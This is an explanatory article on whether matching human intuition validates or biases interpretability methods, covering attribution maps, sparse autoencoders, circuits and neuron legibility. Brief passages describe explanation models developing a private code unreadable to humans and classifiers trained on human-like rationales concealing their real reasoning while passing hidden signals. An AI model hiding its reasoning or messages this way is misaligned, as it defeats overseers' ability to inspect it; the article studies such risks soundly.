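# Does agreement with human intuition validate an interpretability method or bias it?

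## What interpretability methods produce and how they are scored

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks and other machine learning models reach their outputs. Training sets a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, and nobody can read the reason for an output directly from those numbers. Interpretability methods turn them into something a person can inspect, such as a heatmap over a photograph or a diagram of the model's parts that together perform a task. Researchers often judge these methods by checking whether the results match what people expect. They disagree about whether such a match is evidence that a method works, or whether relying on it biases them towards methods that return what people already believe.

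A heatmap can correctly show what a classifier relies on even when a person would consider it irrelevant to the answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. Both did very well on the usual accuracy test. The researchers then drew heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most to each classifier's answer "horse". The heatmap for the first classifier, a deep neural network, highlighted the horse and its rider. The heatmap for the second, an older design, highlighted a small source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut out the tag, the second classifier's "horse" decision weakened sharply, while the first classifier's barely changed. When they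 pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the second classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to copyright marks on photographs from Flickr, and adds that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge overlooked them for many years.

The heatmap that highlights the corner is correct, but it would look broken to a grader who doesn't know about the tags.

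### Four kinds of output

The heatmaps in the horse case are attribution maps, also called saliency maps. An attribution method scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its contribution to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it backward, layer by layer, among the units that produced it, until each pixel p has a share Rₚ. The shares add up to the output: R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x).

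Attribution methods differ in what they count as a contribution. The simplest ones use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny network on which this goes wrong: its output equals x while x is below 1 and stays flat at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 is what took the output from 0 to 1. Their own method, integrated gradients, starts at a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, for instance), moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradients along the way:

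aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the tiny network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so x receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is full credit.

A probe works on a model's internal values instead of its inputs. For each input, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activation h. The researcher labels many inputs for some property (whether a word is a noun, say) and trains a small classifier to predict the label from h alone: ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training sets W and b. If the probe predicts well, the activation contains information about the property, but later layers may never use that information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

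Someone has to choose a probe's property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with almost every zᵢ equal to zero

In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), that pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Each direction is called a "feature", which is active when its coefficient is above zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries of up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. Training does not name the features, so a person or another model has to study the texts on which a feature is active and guess what they have in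 common.

Circuits are more ambitious, because a circuit is a claim about how a small set of components and connections carries out one task. The best-known example concerns the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". The published circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, consists of attention heads, components that move information from one word position to another. Researchers test such a claim by intervention: they change an internal value and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, then run it again with the activation of component S replaced by the one it had on a different prompt. The effect of S is the difference

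s(S) = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M might be how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". Ablation is the blunter variant, in which the replacement is zero or an average value. If replacing the whole circuit destroys the behaviour, the circuit is necessary for it. If the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced, the circuit is sufficient. Real circuits rarely pass both tests cleanly while staying small, and Barez and colleagues put the typical share of the behaviour that a circuit explains at 60–80%. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture follows the same logic, applied to the input.

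### Human agreement and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that evaluations often confuse. Plausibility, or human agreement, is how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing, whether or not the model works that way. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's computation. Faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

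It is easy to build an explainer that is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its sentences will sound right because its training rewards that, but nothing guarantees that they describe what the model did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found a similar defect in some widely used attribution methods, whose maps do not depend on the model at all.

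The heatmap on the source tag is the opposite case, faithful and implausible. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, constructed a cleaner example using a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Such a classifier has an exact explanation, in which each pixel contributes its weight times its value. This explanation scored 100% on the pointing game, which counts how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. They then raised the weight of the top left corner pixel by the same amount for all ten digits. Every digit's score rose equally, so no prediction changed and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the corner pixel was now the largest contributor, and the pointing game score dropped to zero. The explanation was an exact account of the arithmetic both times, though it was arguably less useful after the change, because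 it ranked first a pixel that gives no reason for choosing a 7 over a 1.

Explanations in words can also fail in both directions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models. One turns an internal activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the text could be highly plausible but unfaithful. It also points out that the two models could develop a private code, gibberish from which the second model recovers the activation but a human reader learns nothing. The paper does not report finding such a code.

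### Where human agreement enters a score

For attribution maps the usual measure is overlap. Early developers simply looked at the maps and judged whether the highlighted parts seemed right. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how later tests, the pointing game among them, turned this into a number by comparing maps with boxes that people had drawn. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, offer three such numbers. Let G be the set of pixels or words that people marked and S the set that the method highlighted. Then

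- IoU coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the strictest, which reaches 1 only if the two sets are identical;
- ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the human marks that the method also highlighted;
- saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the highlighting that falls on human marks.

A heatmap confined to a source tag in the corner shares no pixels with a box around the horse, so it scores zero on all three. Calling G "ground truth" can be confusing because its marks record what people would use. Ground truth about a model is the mechanism or cause it is known to use, usually because someone built or trained it into the model.

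Researchers also ask people for ratings. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how important two concepts seemed to the model, one of them a caption in the picture. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either saw no significant difference or picked the wrong concept. The experimenters could identify wrong answers only because they had trained the models themselves and knew roughly which concept each one relied on. Without that knowledge, the ratings would have shown only the workers' impressions. Barez and colleagues describe a more demanding variant, in which people predict the model's output on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy. This score depends on the model's behaviour, though not necessarily on its mechanism.

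SAE features are checked against human intuition when people try to name them. A feature counts as interpretable if a person can read the texts that activate it most strongly and say what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that fails this test even though its effect on the output is easy to describe. When active, it makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Anyone who judged it by its inputs would have dismissed it as noise.

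Nobody can read the texts for millions of features, so language models now write and grade most of the descriptions. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, one model receives 40 short excerpts on which a feature is active and writes a description. A second model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and its success is measured by an automated interpretability score, which has several versions. In simulation scoring, the second model predicts the strength of the activity at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation with the real values. In detection, which is coarser, it judges only whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the feature is active.

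These scores depend partly on human expectations. Descriptions are checked against the feature's real activity, which human opinion doesn't affect. But the scores require a short description in ordinary words to be enough to predict that activity, so a feature that tracks something real gets a low score if people have no phrase for it. The scores are also noisy. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the steps of the pipeline one at a time and compared the effect with that of switching to another type of SAE. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small research model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The ten best features under one random draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best under another.

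Circuit researchers can score a new method by how well its results match a reference circuit, meaning one that researchers described earlier. *The Story is Not the Science*, a 2026 paper on evaluating research by AI agents, sets replication tasks from ten published benchmarks and treats their circuits as ground truth. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work out what each component does in six published circuit analyses. A second language model then compared the agent's descriptions with those of the human experts. The agent did fairly well, but some of the disagreements arose because the human descriptions were subjective or incomplete, so a correct answer could be marked wrong.

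### One comparison, two uses

People use the overlap between a heatmap and a human-drawn box to evaluate either the model or the attribution method. Boggust and colleagues take the attribution method as given and ask whether the model reasons as people do. Low overlap then suggests that the model relies on context, such as train tracks for a locomotive, or snow when it wrongly answers "arctic fox". They do not claim to have tested the fidelity of the attribution methods, which they call "an orthogonal issue". Developers who score a new method with the pointing game instead assume that the model relies on the object, and read low overlap as a fault in the method.

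Each inference borrows the premise that the other is meant to establish. Wang and Wang lay out the possible combinations, which look like this for the horse classifiers:

| What the model relies on | Heatmap | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| The horse | Faithful | High |
| The horse | Unfaithful | Low |
| The source tag | Faithful | Low |
| The source tag | Unfaithful | Uncertain |

A low score is consistent with three of the four rows. A high score is little more informative, because an unfaithful heatmap for the tag classifier may well highlight the horse. The second row is also too optimistic, because a procedure that ignores the model and traces the edges in the photograph would tend to highlight the horse too. Wang and Wang also expect an edge detector to do well at the pointing game.

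Every empirical test of integrated gradients that Sundararajan and colleagues could think of confused errors of the model with errors of the attribution method. They argued from axioms instead, for example that a feature must receive some credit if changing it alone changes the output. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, call the comparison with human expectation a typical confirmation bias, and note that the model's true reasoning, against which an explanation could be checked, is usually unavailable.

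In the horse case, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same attribution method to both classifiers. Judged by an overlap score, the method would have passed on one and failed on the other. The experiment with the tag showed that the second heatmap was right, and that experiment did not depend on where a person would have looked for the horse.

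## The case that agreement with people is good evidence

Agreement with human intuition can count as evidence even if models do not always reason as people do, as long as they sometimes do and researchers can find out when. If a classifier relies on the horse in an image and an attribution method misses it, there is no reason to trust that method on more unusual cases.

### Calibration on familiar cases

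People check a thermometer in melting ice before they use it on something of unknown temperature. Researchers can likewise check an interpretability method on a model that they already know relies on the same things a person would. If an image classifier stops answering "horse" only when researchers cut the horse out of the picture, then a method that highlights the sky as the reason for that answer is wrong.

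It is less obvious what to conclude when the method highlights the horse. Say that a method tracks the model if its results depend on what the model computes. Let s be the chance that a tracking method matches human expectation on the test, and q the chance that a non-tracking method does. Bayes' rule gives

odds of tracking after a match = odds before × s/q

odds of tracking after a mismatch = odds before × (1 − s)/(1 − q)

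With even odds beforehand, s = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a match makes the odds 9 to 1, so confidence that the method tracks the model rises from 50% to 90%. Keeping s at 0.9 and changing only q gives:

| q | Confidence after a match | Confidence after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

A match is good evidence only if q is small, and whether it is small is an empirical question. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several families of methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights.

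On familiar cases, a mismatch with intuition can be strong evidence that a method is broken even when a match is only weak evidence that it works. If the test is so easy that a tracking method almost never fails it (s = 0.99), then even with q = 0.8, a failure cuts confidence in the method from 50% to about 5%, while a pass raises it only to 55%.

Repeating the test adds little evidence. Two passes at 9 to 1 would give odds of 81 to 1 only if, for a method that doesn't track the model, passing once made passing again no more likely. But a procedure that traces edges passes on the second horse for the same reason as on the first. Harder tests provide better evidence. In a photograph of a horse beside a car, edge tracing highlights both, whichever answer the researcher asks about. A method that doesn't use the model would have more trouble producing a map that moves from the horse to the car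 when the question changes.

Estimating s also requires knowing how the model reasons. For the classifier that relied on the source tag, a method that tracks the model's reasoning should not highlight the horse. If s is 0.05 for this classifier and q is still 0.1, a heatmap that highlights the horse lowers confidence in the method from 50% to 33%. The calibration argument therefore applies only after another experiment has shown that the model's reasoning is ordinary.

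### Explanations are for people

An exact account of a model's computation is useless if no one can understand it. Pinto and Paquette (2024) base their criteria for explanations on this idea in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, using examples from educational software. In their scheme, a useful explanation must meet a minimum standard for both faithfulness and intelligibility. Plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility because it matters for making sense of an explanation. For example, they consider it implausible that a model would classify a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem. If such an explanation is faithful, they take it as evidence of a fault in the model, which may have picked up noise in its training data.

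This makes agreement part of what a method is supposed to deliver, but not a sign of faithfulness. Pinto and Paquette describe intelligibility and faithfulness as independent.

Plausibility is also less closely tied to intelligibility than it seems, because people can understand things they didn't expect. Nobody expected the horse classifier to rely on a source tag, but anyone can quickly understand that it did. Pinto and Paquette's own case study supports this. They designed a questionnaire about a small network that detects students who game a tutoring program. Participants see patterns over 24 variables, labelled only v01 to v24, and predict the network's answer or pick the change that would reverse it. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that people could succeed at this without understanding what the network is for. Such people would have no expectations for the patterns to match.

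Teaching also changes what people can understand. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had chess grandmasters solve puzzles that embodied concepts from AlphaZero, the company's chess-playing system. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their commentary suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas explicitly, though it is hard to judge how completely. Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists cannot understand. Krenn calls this unacceptable because understanding is the whole goal of physics. But Krenn's remedy is to build tools that break such solutions into manageable pieces, which is different from preferring solutions that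 already look familiar.

If human understanding is a goal, researchers need a way to measure it. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, presented by Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, describes PASTA, the largest attempt for images. It covers 1,000 images from four datasets, seven types of classifier and 20 explanation methods. Twenty-four trained annotators rated the explanations on six questions, with five ratings for each pairing of explanation and question, or about 633,000 ratings in all. The first question, whether the explanation was consistent with how the annotator would explain the predicted class, measures human agreement almost directly. Others concerned trust, ease of understanding, and how much the explanation changed when the image was altered. The researchers kept the questions separate because the answers can differ.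 For example, a heatmap that highlights a dog to explain the answer "cat" is clear but implausible.

On most questions the annotators preferred heatmaps to explanations that list concepts. They also rated heatmaps for ResNet50, an older image network, higher than heatmaps for newer designs. Researchers developed many of these methods on ResNet50, and Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the methods may be biased towards it.

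Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings, so that developers could get a score without recruiting people. On the first question, its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with the annotators' most common answer, compared with 0.84 for a single annotator. When the model chose the most appealing of several heatmaps for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all the methods. They conclude that appeal need not reduce faithfulness. However, both faithfulness scores are close to zero on a correlation scale, so there was little faithfulness to reduce.

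A second experiment is more revealing. RISE is an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and favours the masks under which the classifier still gives its answer strongly. Kazmierczak and colleagues mixed in the predicted human rating:

weight of a mask = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's score

For a picture labelled "home or hotel", they report:

| λ | Predicted rating | Faithfulness |
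|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |

At λ = 1, when only the predicted rating counted, the method began to highlight regions without justification and to omit others. On a second picture, labelled "Renaissance", faithfulness hardly changed. Two pictures are too few to show how common the trade-off is, but Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that optimising for preference alone neglects the model's true behaviour. The purpose argument still holds as long as agreement is not the only requirement.

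### Whether models learn human categories

The calibration argument would apply much more widely if models usually reasoned in ways familiar to people, and there is some reason to expect that they do. Most models learn from text that people wrote, photographs that people took and labels that people chose, so a model that predicts this material well may need many of the categories that people used to produce it.

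The best-known convergence claim is stronger and concerns models in general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are like shadows cast by the same world, and a model that learns enough from either should recover the same structure behind them.

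To test this, they gave captioned pictures to pairs of models, one of which received the picture and the other the caption. For each item x they found its k nearest neighbours among the activations of model A and again among those of model B, and measured the overlap:

alignment at x = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

The score is high when both models place a picture of a harbour near the same other items. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision models, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest scores were around 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement.

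Part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. The paper corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the pairing between the two models' items to estimate the scores expected by chance, then calibrating the real score against them. After this correction, most of the convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The models' nearest neighbours still overlapped, but the exact distances between those neighbours no longer agreed. The paper therefore proposes a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on which things are close to which.

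Even the Platonic version would not by itself make models readable to people. If we rotate any network's whole activation space, replacing every activation h with Rh, distances do not change, since |Rh − Rh′| = |h − h′|. Every item therefore keeps its neighbours, and the alignment score between the old and new representations is a perfect 1. But each coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones, so a coordinate that used to stand for "horse" no longer does. The neighbour score therefore cannot show whether people can read a representation one component at a time.

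Two models might also share a category for which people have no concept. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the idea that networks compute with discrete features, its author similarly says that a network could mostly manipulate real features that are very hard to understand. Huh and colleagues cite work that finds similarities between networks and brain activity, which is closer to what the argument needs, but such similarities don't provide a description in words. Convergence makes human categories a sensible first guess but doesn't show how often that guess is right.

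### The Dallas experiment

The guess that a model may solve a problem the way a person would has held up in some direct tests. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but a model could have memorised a direct association between the two cities.

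The researchers trained a substitute for part of the model, made of sparse features similar to those of an SAE. For this one prompt, they traced which active features drove which others. They then read the texts on which the features were active, and grouped features with related meanings under names. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" group drove the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group drove the "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" together drove "say Austin". A weaker path led directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model used the association as well as the two steps.

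Until then, the diagram was a story that people would find convincing, but the researchers went on to intervene on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, while "say a capital" was largely unaffected. When they suppressed "capital", the reverse happened. They also recorded the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and used them to replace the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although replacements that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

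The swap is a severe test of the names people gave the features. If the features labeled "Texas" actually did something else, we would have no reason to expect swapping in "California" to yield the right capital, let alone to expect the same operation to work for an empire that no longer exists. The q in the likelihood ratio is therefore very small for this outcome.

A track record has to include failures as well as successes, though. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the same paper describes a way of adding numbers that people would not have guessed. The researchers also used the names only to choose which swap to try. The evidence that the names were right was the answer "Sacramento" that followed the swap.

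### Legible neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued that most cases are like this. His argument concerns neurons, the individual units of a network, each of which has a single number as its activation. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting neurons directly because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. SAEs became popular as a way to separate those concepts.

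In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata says that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the original evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the new reading, reported in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, but with the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of them easy to interpret.

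The change is just as large for language models. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that look mixed came to detect more in small steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

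If this is right, it is an important example for the position, because researchers blamed the network for neurons that made no sense to them when much of the fault lay in weak tools and a flawed architecture. But the cat-and-car neuron also supports the opposite lesson, since people dismissed it as a jumble for years while it was doing something coherent.

Flexible naming could also make q large again, because a reader who allows links as loose as the one between "iy" and "do it yourself" might find a theme in an arbitrary collection of texts. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

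Descriptions that make predictions are less exposed to this problem. In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and then tested the descriptions. From a description alone, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "ships" would often separate passages about the Titanic from random text. Two other tests were harder. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A model could also use the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be unlikely if the descriptions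 were only themes that someone had read into the examples.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", which an automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention. Like the reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found, this neuron makes sense only when you look at its output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and used them to detect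 harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives an independent reason to expect legible neurons: packing concepts together in them would create too much interference. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between layers, so even on this account not every part of a model is easy to read. Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01%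 of a leading model's workings. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it carries over to their unpublished architectures.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because a person can understand most of the parts of a machine without understanding the machine. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if all those neurons had accurate names, no person could read 286,000 names to understand the choice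 of one word. The group has not yet tested the 90% claim itself.

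## The case that agreement with people selects the wrong methods

Researchers most need interpretability methods to reveal the things a model does that people would not recognise, and an agreement score penalises a method each time it reveals one. This is true even if people would recognise most of what a model does, as the case for agreement requires.

### A hundred images

Take a classifier that gets the answer "horse" from the horse in 80 of 100 photographs, and from a shortcut, such as a source tag, in the other 20. Method A always highlights what the classifier used. Method B always outlines the horse and ignores the classifier. If a grader expects to see a horse highlighted every time, the results are:

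| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 100 images | 80 | 100 |
| Faithful heatmaps | 100 | 80 |
| Shortcuts revealed, out of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement on the 80 ordinary images | 80 | 80 |

B scores higher because of the 20 images on which it is wrong. More generally, if a method reveals a share t of the shortcuts and outlines the horse in every other image, its agreement score is 100 − 20t, so each shortcut it reveals lowers its score by one point.

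The last row is what survives of the calibration argument. Agreement is necessary on images where researchers know that the classifier relies on the horse, but it isn't sufficient, because A and B tie and only the omitted images could separate them. (In the terms of the likelihood ratio, s and q are both 1.)

The penalty is smaller if shortcuts are rare. With one shortcut in 100 images, A scores 99 to B's 100, a difference that noise in the grading could easily hide. But the score still favors B, and the image with the shortcut is the only one where A's result would be unexpected.

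Real classifiers often use both an object and its surroundings to make a single decision. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) sorted explanations of several vision models by whether their concepts were relevant to the behaviour. Plausible explanations were more common than implausible ones, but a significant share mixed relevant and spurious concepts. Overlap scores penalise faithful explanations in these cases too. If a classifier draws 70% of its evidence from a horse and 30% from the fence behind it, a faithful heatmap puts 70% of its highlighting on the horse and scores lower than an outline of the horse, which scores 100%.

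### Selection by readability

The bias grows when researchers apply the same preference at several stages. Most methods have settings, such as the baseline in integrated gradients or the sparsity penalty in an SAE. If a setting changes t, a developer who tunes it for agreement will reach t = 0, where agreement, 100 − 20t, is highest. Kazmierczak and colleagues saw something similar on one of their two pictures, where faithfulness fell by two-thirds when only the predicted human rating counted.

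Developers then build on whichever method scored best. Suppose each generation of methods reveals half as many shortcuts as the one before. Agreement rises from 80 to 90 to 95, which looks like steady progress, while the number of shortcuts revealed falls from 20 to 10 to 5.

Choosing which heatmaps to publish can also hide shortcuts. Suppose a paper has room for five. A random five from method A's hundred would include at least one shortcut 68% of the time. If the researchers instead pick the five that are easiest to read, readers see five heatmaps that highlight horses, the same five that method B would have produced.

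Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objects to evaluating methods by intuition because researchers too often treat a result that makes sense to them as a conclusion, when it is only a hypothesis. If a picture of what excites a neuron looks like a dog, the neuron may detect dogs, or it may do something more complicated that correlates with dogs. Casper wants researchers to test this by removing the neuron and seeing what the network can no longer do. Casper also invokes Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Optimising for intuition favours methods that explain simple mechanisms, and choosing the best-looking examples favours methods with a good best case, whereas safety depends on the average or worst case.

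To get an unbiased sample of the field, Casper took every paper with "interpretability" in its title from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Casper judged that none of the four tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. One called its own attributions "obviously better" than the alternatives. Four papers are a small sample, though, and a paper can lack a practical test without relying on intuition.

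The evidence about SAEs is better. The largest dictionary in Anthropic's 2024 work on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had about 34 million features, so any published selection, such as the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature, is a tiny fraction of them. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce the main results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, a smaller open model. They could extract features and steer the model's output by artificially strengthening a feature. But the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that the demonstrations are compelling in selected cases but not yet reliable enough for safety. They used a different model and different SAEs, so their result is evidence about how far the original demonstrations generalise and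 doesn't show that those demonstrations were wrong.

Ronge and colleagues also quote Anthropic researchers who checked what features meant by turning them up and down to see whether outputs changed "in intuitive ways". Even with an intervention, a test still depends on human expectations if the researchers accept only the effects they expected.

Some features are also easier to detect than others, whoever is looking. *Representation biases* (2025) warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the features that produce strong signals in a network's activity and neglect others that matter to its computation. The easily detected features are real, and the paper grants that they play an important causal role, but researchers may mistake them for everything the network computes.

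Other parts of machine learning have some protection against this, because a new method has to beat the old ones on an established benchmark. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that interpretability lacks both agreed standards and clear signals of success. *Interpreto* (2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, lists three possible reasons why a concept is unreadable: a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation. It says there is no way to determine which is the cause. Researchers who discard an unreadable feature therefore can't easily check whether they removed noise or a finding.

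### Human judgement as a test of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They would also exclude correct answers supplied by people, because these describe what the model should have done, and a method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would be relying on reasoning that the model never used.

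The argument counts against judging a heatmap by intuition alone. Someone who has trained a classifier to use a tag, or tested it with the horse cut out of the picture, knows something about the model and can reject a heatmap on that basis.

Explanations can even improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the highlights that look more sensible and so make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect what the model did.

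Training a model to give human-like explanations can also hide its reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses text classifiers with two parts. A selector marks some words, and a predictor gives the answer after seeing only those words. Researchers had therefore considered the marked words a faithful explanation. But consider a film review that calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and says the reviewer is only disappointed that it is so short. The model might classify this review as negative because of the word "Iran", and change its answer if the word were "Hawaii". People rarely give a country's name as their reason, so a selector trained to imitate human explanations learns to mark something else. It could choose "negative" because of "Iran" but mark "disappointed", which leads the predictor to answer "negative"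 too. The explanation would then match what a person would say while concealing the model's prejudice.

That case is hypothetical, but Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether selectors can pass a decision to the predictor in a way that readers would miss. They gave another network only the pattern of marked positions, without the words. On news articles with four topics, this network identified the topic 35–42% of the time for three existing systems, compared with 25% by chance. The pattern therefore carries information about the answer, though they note that this doesn't prove the predictor uses that information.

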